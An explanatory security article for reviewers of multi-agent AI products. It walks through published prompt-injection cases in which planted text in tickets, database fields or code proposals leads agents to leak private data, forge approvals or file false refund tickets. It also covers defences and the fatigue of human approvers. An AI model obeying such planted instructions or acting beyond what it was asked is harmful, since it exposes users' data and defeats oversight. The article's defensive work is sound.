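AppOmni's attack needed a record that an outsider could write in, a second agent to do the copying, an administrator's rights, and an update that nobody had to approve. None of these is specific to ServiceNow, so a buyer or security reviewer can check any multi-agent product for them by asking whose text an agent can read, which other agents it can assign tasks to, whose rights apply when it does, and which actions a person must approve.

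### Whose text can an agent read?

Almost any text field can carry an injected prompt, though support tickets and incoming emails are the obvious places to look. In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) put one in the department-name column of a staff database.

The test system had an orchestrator, which divided up each user's request, and two agents under it. One agent turned questions into database queries and the other sent emails. The database agent could read a private table of social security numbers only when the user had the right to see it. The attacker therefore had to wait, as in AppOmni's test, until a privileged user asked an innocent question that retrieved the planted text. If the attack worked, the database agent fetched the numbers and told the orchestrator to have them sent to the attacker, which the email agent then did.

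Naik and colleagues tried ten such texts on five models from 2025. They also ran a version closer to AppOmni's attack, with no email agent, in which the attacker's text was an instruction to copy the private data into a table that everyone could read. The results table gives the average number of user questions per successful theft, for a mid-sized database whose structure the attacker didn't know.

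| Model | Emailing the data out | Copying it to the public table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20 | 41 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34 | 46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | no leak | 450 |
| o4-mini | no leak | 500 |

Each figure comes from about 500 runs, so a rate of one in 450 or 500 means roughly one success. Naik and colleagues report that at least one attack succeeded against every model except Claude Sonnet 4, but this is true only of the version that emails the data. o4-mini emailed the data once, when the attacker knew the database's structure. In the version that copies the data instead, Sonnet 4 copied private data from the smallest database about once in 78 questions. The researchers suspect that its training made it wary of strange email addresses. A reviewer who tests only whether an agent will email secrets to a stranger could miss the kind of theft AppOmni demonstrated.

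Which model each agent runs on also matters. When the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 as the orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini for the agents under it, data leaked about once in every 6 to 16 questions. The weaker model paraphrased the planted instruction, so the text that reached the stronger one didn't look suspicious. With the models swapped, most set-ups didn't leak. A vendor that names only the orchestrator's model hasn't given enough information, because the agents under it read the outsider's text.

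Text that reaches an agent through a tool deserves more suspicion than text a user types. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) listed 14 routes for prompt injection and tried 50 texts on each against a six-agent system for analysing financial documents. Attacks through tool results worked 43% of the time, compared with 19% for attacks through the user's input.

Those rates probably overstate the danger in a current product, because Paul and Nandy used models from 2024 and reported the worst result of three. Newer models vary widely in how well they resist injection. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the testing firm Trajectory Labs ran 72 injection scenarios, ten times each, against coding agents with no extra safeguards. The attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models and 19.03% of the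 time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic commissioned the test, so the comparison calls for some caution.

### Which other agents can it set to work?

A vendor may answer this with a diagram of its agents and the connections between them. *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes a case where a diagram wouldn't have helped, because nobody had connected the agents on purpose. Lisichkin, of Pillar Security, found the problem in the public code repository of Google's Agent Development Kit, a toolkit for building agents.

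Anyone can propose a change to that code. A triage agent read the proposals and had three tools, for fetching a proposal's details, labeling it, and posting a comment. A second agent, reserved for maintainers, started work when a trusted account posted a comment that began with the agent's name. The triage agent posted through an account called adk-bot, which counted as trusted because Google had made it a collaborator. So text in a proposal could start the second agent by getting the triage agent to post the right comment.

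Lisichkin confirmed this in a replica of the set-up, not in Google's live repository. The second agent could run any shell command, and it held a token (a digital key) that could edit other people's comments and approve proposed changes. The triage agent's three tools could do none of these things. In AppOmni's main test, by contrast, both agents had the same administrator's rights. An attacker could have used the second agent's token in Google's repository to forge a convincing record of a maintainer asking for a review and an automated reviewer approving the code.

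Within days, Google added two more automated workflows with the same flaw. One analysed issues that outsiders opened, and the other wrote code to fix an issue when a trusted account asked. Both could access adk-bot's long-lived token and Google Cloud credentials. Lisichkin demonstrated stealing the token, starting from text in an issue, but couldn't establish whether the token would have let an attacker change the main code directly.

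Google replied that a maintainer would still have had to merge any malicious change, and that code went through another internal review before reaching Google's own codebase. It paid no reward for the first report but hardened the repository and removed the later workflows.

A reviewer should check what events start each agent and whether another agent can cause them. For example, a tool for posting comments is a risk if another agent acts on those comments.

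In Amazon's Bedrock, a cloud service for building agents, a supervisor agent's prompt lists the collaborators it can call. The list makes a reviewer's work easier but doesn't prevent misuse, as *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents* shows. Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, attacked a demonstration app for managing energy use, with one supervisor and three collaborators. By typing into the app's chatbot, the researchers learned what each collaborator did and had the supervisor forward a message, unaltered, to the one they chose. That agent then filed a false support ticket asking for a refund.

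Unit 42 typed its attacks in as a legitimate user of the chatbot, so this test is weaker evidence about text planted in a record. The app used Amazon's default prompts, and Unit 42 had left off Bedrock's Guardrails, which filter what goes into and out of the agents, and a pre-processing step that screens requests first. Turning on the Guardrail against prompt attacks stopped everything Unit 42 had tried, and the team found no flaw in Bedrock itself. A buyer should ask whether such filters are on by default, and whether they also inspect what tools return and what agents send one another.

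Paul and Nandy tested defences for that last channel. Without them, injection from one agent to another worked 31% of the time. The route most like AppOmni's, where planted text makes an agent request work from agents outside the intended chain, worked 26% of the time. When each agent cryptographically signed its messages and attached a record of where they came from, the 31% success rate fell to 2.8%. Filters at every agent's boundary, fixed tool permissions for each role and a monitor for unusual message traffic brought it down to 1.2%.

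Across all 14 routes, Paul and Nandy report a fall from 31.2% to 4.2%. The first number is the average of their four categories of attack, weighted by the number of routes in each. The same calculation for the defended system gives:

(3 × 3.8% + 4 × 4.6% + 4 × 1.2% + 3 × 3.4%) ÷ 14 = 3.2%

So one of the published figures is probably wrong, though the drop is large either way. The defences added 225 milliseconds to a 4.8-second job, and the boundary filter had a false-positive rate of 2.3%.

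The result for signatures is harder to apply to AppOmni's attack. A signature proves which agent sent a message, but a misled agent would still sign its request, just as adk-bot's comment really came from adk-bot. The record of origin could help if the receiver refuses work that began with a stranger's text. Paul and Nandy also used a fixed set of attacks and acknowledge that an attacker who adapts to the defences might do better.

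### Whose rights apply after the hand-over?

By default, ServiceNow's second agent keeps the permissions of the person who made the request, while the agent in Google's repository had its own account. Both arrangements can be unsafe, because the person may be an administrator and other systems may trust the agent's account.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies co-wrote in May 2026, warns of both problems under privilege risks: confused deputies, and compromises that spread when one agent fully trusts another. The agencies add that the logs will look legitimate because a trusted identity carried out the actions.

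Under configuration risks, they warn against checking an agent's permissions only at start-up instead of at every call, and against weak separation between agents. In their example, an attacker compromises a scheduling component connected to an agent that triages support tickets, exploits permissions that the system never rechecks, and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

Like AppOmni, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to separate agents by function, limit what each can do, and watch for behaviour that departs from the original task. The agencies go further by asking for a separate identity for each agent, strict controls on hand-offs, and fresh authorisation of every request. They also say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out an agent that reads the whole company's tickets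 with an administrator's rights.

Rechecking authorisation wouldn't have stopped AppOmni's attack, because the administrator had the rights to pass every check. A better check would also cover whose text could have influenced the request.

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, built one called SEAgent. It uses mandatory access control, in which the system enforces fixed rules whatever an agent decides to do. It works in three steps:

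1. Before the agents run, somebody labels each tool, agent and database. The labels record whether its content is trustworthy and how sensitive its actions are.
2. While the agents work, SEAgent keeps a graph of which of them has passed information to which.
3. Before a tool runs, SEAgent compares the path leading to it with a list of forbidden patterns, and blocks the call if one matches.

One of the rules amounts to this:

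unfiltered external source → anything → tool that writes or executes, of moderate or high sensitivity: deny

The path can pass through any number of agents, so a hand-over between agents doesn't hide where the information came from. In AppOmni's test, the path ran from the planted ticket through the categorising agent and the record-management agent to the update tool. SEAgent should block that update even if neither agent's model detected anything odd, and even though an administrator had started the task. A company would have to label its tickets as unfiltered and external, which it might not think to do with its own records.

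Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants attacks in simulated banking, travel and office tasks. Attacks succeeded 39.14% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent. SEAgent interfered little with normal work in most of their tests. It wrongly blocked 5.13% of tasks that needed three or more tools, and none of the simpler ones. Switching on the component that carries information from one request to the next lowered correctness from 72.97% to 68.29% and increased the time for a one-tool task from 1.83 to 5.79 seconds.

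There is less evidence on hand-overs between agents. Ji and colleagues give a worked example in which SEAgent stops a malicious search agent from getting a smart-lock agent to open a front door. They ran a larger multi-agent benchmark without enforcing the rules, so it doesn't show how many legitimate hand-overs SEAgent would block. It could block many on a help desk, because a technician who asks for a ticket summary and a follow-up task sends information along the same path as the attack, and a rule based only on the path can't distinguish the two. SEAgent can ask the user about such cases instead of blocking them, but then its protection depends on the user's judgement.

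### What must a person approve?

Like AppOmni, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend human approval. They want it for any action that has a high impact or is hard to reverse, with the system's designers or operators, not the agent, deciding which actions those are. This advice is sound for a handful of decisions a day but works much less well when approval requests are constant.

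Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use its coding agent and swapped one permission request in each session for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these results while making that check the default. The testers also weren't working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than usual. Even so, the drop within a session would be expected if people had stopped reading the requests.

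People did better in a shorter, gentler test. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Those who decided on each action separately still allowed about 40% of those seven.

Letting people write standing rules in advance made things worse. About 60% of the unrequested actions went through, mostly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then said yes when the agent asked. The customisable approval policies that a vendor advertises may therefore offer less protection than they seem to.

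More approval requests can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends a reviewer five requests a day with one that sends five hundred. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the reviewer is primed to click yes and may approve a dangerous one. The comparison is an illustration, not a measurement, but Anthropic's results suggest the same thing.

It therefore makes sense to save approvals for the most important steps, such as a hand-over from an agent that has read outside text to one that can write data. Anthropic found that users approve 97% of individual permission requests but reject 39% of the plans its agent proposes. Some of those rejections are surely about quality, not safety, but they suggest that people read the plans. A useful approval request would name the record the agent wants to change, the source of the new text and the author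 of that source. An administrator who saw that a stranger's ticket had led to the update would have a fair chance of stopping AppOmni's attack.

The reviewer should also find out what the approver can do besides approve or reject an action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two options in Amazon's Bedrock Agents. One prompts the user to confirm a proposed action, and the other returns control to a person, who can change the details before the action is carried out.

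Finally, requiring approval gives little protection if an agent can grant it. In Google's repository, a comment from a trusted account counted as a maintainer's permission, and the triage agent could post such a comment. Lisichkin advises companies not to tie agents to human accounts, and to separate agents of different privilege with a control that planted text can't forge. A reviewer can check whether any agent can write to the place where the product reads human approvals.
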